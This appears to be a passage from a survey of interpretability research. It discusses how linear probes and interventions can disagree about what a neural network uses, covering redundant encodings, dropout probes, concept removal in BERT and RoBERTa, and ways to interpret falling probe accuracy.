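An intervention can also fail because a network stores the same information more than once. Suppose that two activations both record whether a subject is plural, but the network uses only the first and a probe relies on the second. Erasing the second has no effect, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use grammatical number. TCAV has the same problem, because the probe's CAV is (0, 1) and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 0.

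Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of such copying in BERT. They split each 768-number vector at the fourth layer in half and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's dependency tree. The first half contained 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. Since the halves add up to much more than the whole, most of the information must be in both. Such estimates can be unreliable, but two fine-tuned versions of BERT gave similar results.

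Their solution, the dropout probe, is trained with a random share of the activations switched off at each step. Because any one copy is sometimes missing, the probe learns to use all of them. In the example above, its direction would be about (0.71, 0.71), and the sensitivity would rise from 0 to 0.71.

Tucker and colleagues tested these probes on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog … tall". The missing verb is "was" if the man saw only the girl, and "were", under the paper's intended reading, if "the girl and the dog" belong together. They adjusted BERT's activations until the probe predicted one structure or the other, then compared the probabilities of singular and plural verbs. Dropout probes produced larger shifts than ordinary ones, and changes at earlier layers usually had more effect. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, earlier work with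 ordinary probes had found no evidence that the model used syntax, but tests with dropout probes did. Supplying the correct structure at layer 4 improved the model's answers.

The dropout probes were less accurate at predicting sentence structure than the ordinary probes, but interventions based on them affected the output more. The most accurate probe can therefore be the wrong choice for finding what a network uses. In two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, however, no intervention shifted the probabilities by more than 1%. These models predicted "follows" for every test sentence, so the test may have been unsuitable for them. Very strong interventions with high dropout also made the question-answering model worse again, possibly because the activations had become unnatural.

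*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) shows that removal can fail badly. The study used sentence pairs in which one noun replaces another, such as "animal" for "dog". Whether the second sentence follows from the first depends on the relation between the nouns and on whether the context, for example a negation, reverses the direction of inference. In a RoBERTa model that got 80% of the pairs right, removing both features together raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and removing the correct answer itself lowered it by only 1.6 points. In another RoBERTa model, removing the correct answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

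The lack of effect here cannot mean that the model uses no relevant information, because its answers must depend on some. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that redundant copies of the information remain after the few directions are removed. RoBERTa's output stage also contains a non-linear step, which may use traces that a linear method leaves behind. The researchers propose the opposite test, "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions found by the probes. In this test, accuracy recovered quickly for the noun relation and for both features combined, and more steadily than with random directions. But keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored full accuracy too, so this test also needs many random controls.

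### When probes and models disagree

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* compares the concept information a network carries with the information it uses on individual images. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) created 18 classes of pictures, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Linear classifiers could detect these concepts in the output of five image encoders, and removing one concept mostly left the other two detectable. But after shape was removed, for example, the classifier for the 18 classes still distinguished shapes far better than chance, so it apparently relied on something other than what the concept classifiers had found. The removal method could also be at fault, because Lovering and Pavlick report results after removing only the most salient directions, and removing more damaged all the concepts.

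They also trained a new classifier for the 18 classes at each layer and compared its answers with those implied by the three concept probes. For example, "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth" together imply one particular class. The two sets of answers were about equally accurate across the layers, but in most networks they contained different mistakes until the final layer, where they matched closely for individual images. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, since two classifiers that cannot tell ovals from rectangles would both guess, and would disagree by chance. Still, similar accuracy curves are poor evidence that one computation depends on the other.

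In the largest comparison, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters (21 decoders, 7 encoders like BERT and 4 models that combine the two designs). They trained three syntax probes: the structural probe described earlier, a more constrained version of it, and one that predicted which word each word depends on. For each model, they took a probe from the layer where it recovered sentence structure best, typically in the middle of the network. They compared its score with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests, each with 1,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences.

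The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant, and the dependency probe's score explained none. Of the 13 kinds of grammar in BLiMP, only the agreement of words such as "herself" with their antecedents showed a significant link between accuracy and any syntax probe's score. Even this link may be a coincidence, because a control probe for word meaning, trained without any syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

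Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single links that should decide the answer, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of four difficult tests, most models and their probes were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time. For comparison, if each were right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree 58% of the time. Across whole sentences, only 8 of the 67 tests had at least five models with significantly better probe scores for the pairs they judged correctly.

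These results are a strong reason not to use a syntax probe to predict grammatical performance. They are weaker evidence that the models do not use syntax, because the study changed nothing inside the models. If all 32 models used syntax about equally well, the remaining differences in probe scores might be mostly noise.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) intervened and compared the effects on a probe and on generated text. They gave instruction-tuned models 60 questionnaire statements and asked which of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, each one described. In all the models, linear probes became accurate by about 20% of the way through the network and remained accurate to the end. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons most selective for the traits were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

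At layer 16, Harada and Hamada set the 30% of neurons most selective for a target trait to very high values and suppressed those selective for the original trait. For some traits, this switched the probe's answer to the target more than 80% of the time. The same kind of change at this one layer had almost no effect on the trait name the model generated. Changing 30% of the neurons throughout the model did shift the generated names, but by at most about 50%, and often towards a trait other than the target. The test was small, at 60 statements, and a probe close to the altered neurons is bound to respond more directly than an output many layers later. Still, an intervention can evidently change a probe's answer without changing the model's.

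### What a falling curve can mean

If the accuracy of a linear probe falls between two layers, the network may have lost the information, encoded it differently or finished using it. These explanations can overlap, since a network may use a concept and then discard it. Combining probes with interventions gives some idea of which is right:

| What happened to the concept | Stronger probe at the later layer | Changing the concept at the earlier layer | Changing it at the later layer |
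|---|---|---|---|
| Lost without being used | Fails | No effect | No effect |
| Used, then lost | Fails | Output changes | No effect |
| Encoded differently and still needed | Succeeds | Output changes | Output changes |
| Used, with a copy left over | Succeeds | Output changes | No effect |

The table's interpretations hold only if the intervention is perfect. A linear removal method could miss the new encoding in the third row, making that case look like the fourth. Later layers might compensate for a change at the earlier layer, making a needed concept look unused. A stronger probe can also fail because it has too little training data or is applied to the wrong token.

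Grammatical number in BERT illustrates the last problem. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number in separate sets of directions for nouns and verbs, so a probe trained on one may miss it in the other. They also found that the information reaches the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly by way of other words in the sentence. A probe can still read number almost perfectly at the noun in every layer, so its accuracy curve stays flat while the part of the network that matters for the answer moves elsewhere.
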